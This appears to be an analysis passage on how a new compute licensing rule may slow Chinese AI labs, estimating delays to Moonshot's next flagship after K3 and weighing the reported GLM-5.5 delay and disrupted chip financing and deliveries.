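The Moonshot prediction is the most useful because it can be turned into an elasticity. If each new flagship improves on the last by the same amount, doubling the time between releases halves the pace of improvement. The implied elasticity would then be 0.76 if Moonshot lost 60% of its compute and 0.43 if it lost 80%. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, so a normal schedule would bring the next flagship around January 2027, and the predicted delay would push it past July 2027.

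The first visible effects were on financing and deliveries. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia. These are signs that the rule has reduced future capacity, but neither removed chips that labs were already using.

The delay to GLM-5.5 is weak evidence so far. Reuters reported it on 26 November, a week after the rule took effect and almost three months before existing providers had to have licences. Z.ai might have lost some compute early if a data centre cut it off, but the delay could equally have come from the older chip shortage or the loss of distillation. If training and testing take three to six months, the first models that the February deadline could weaken would come out between about May and August 2027.
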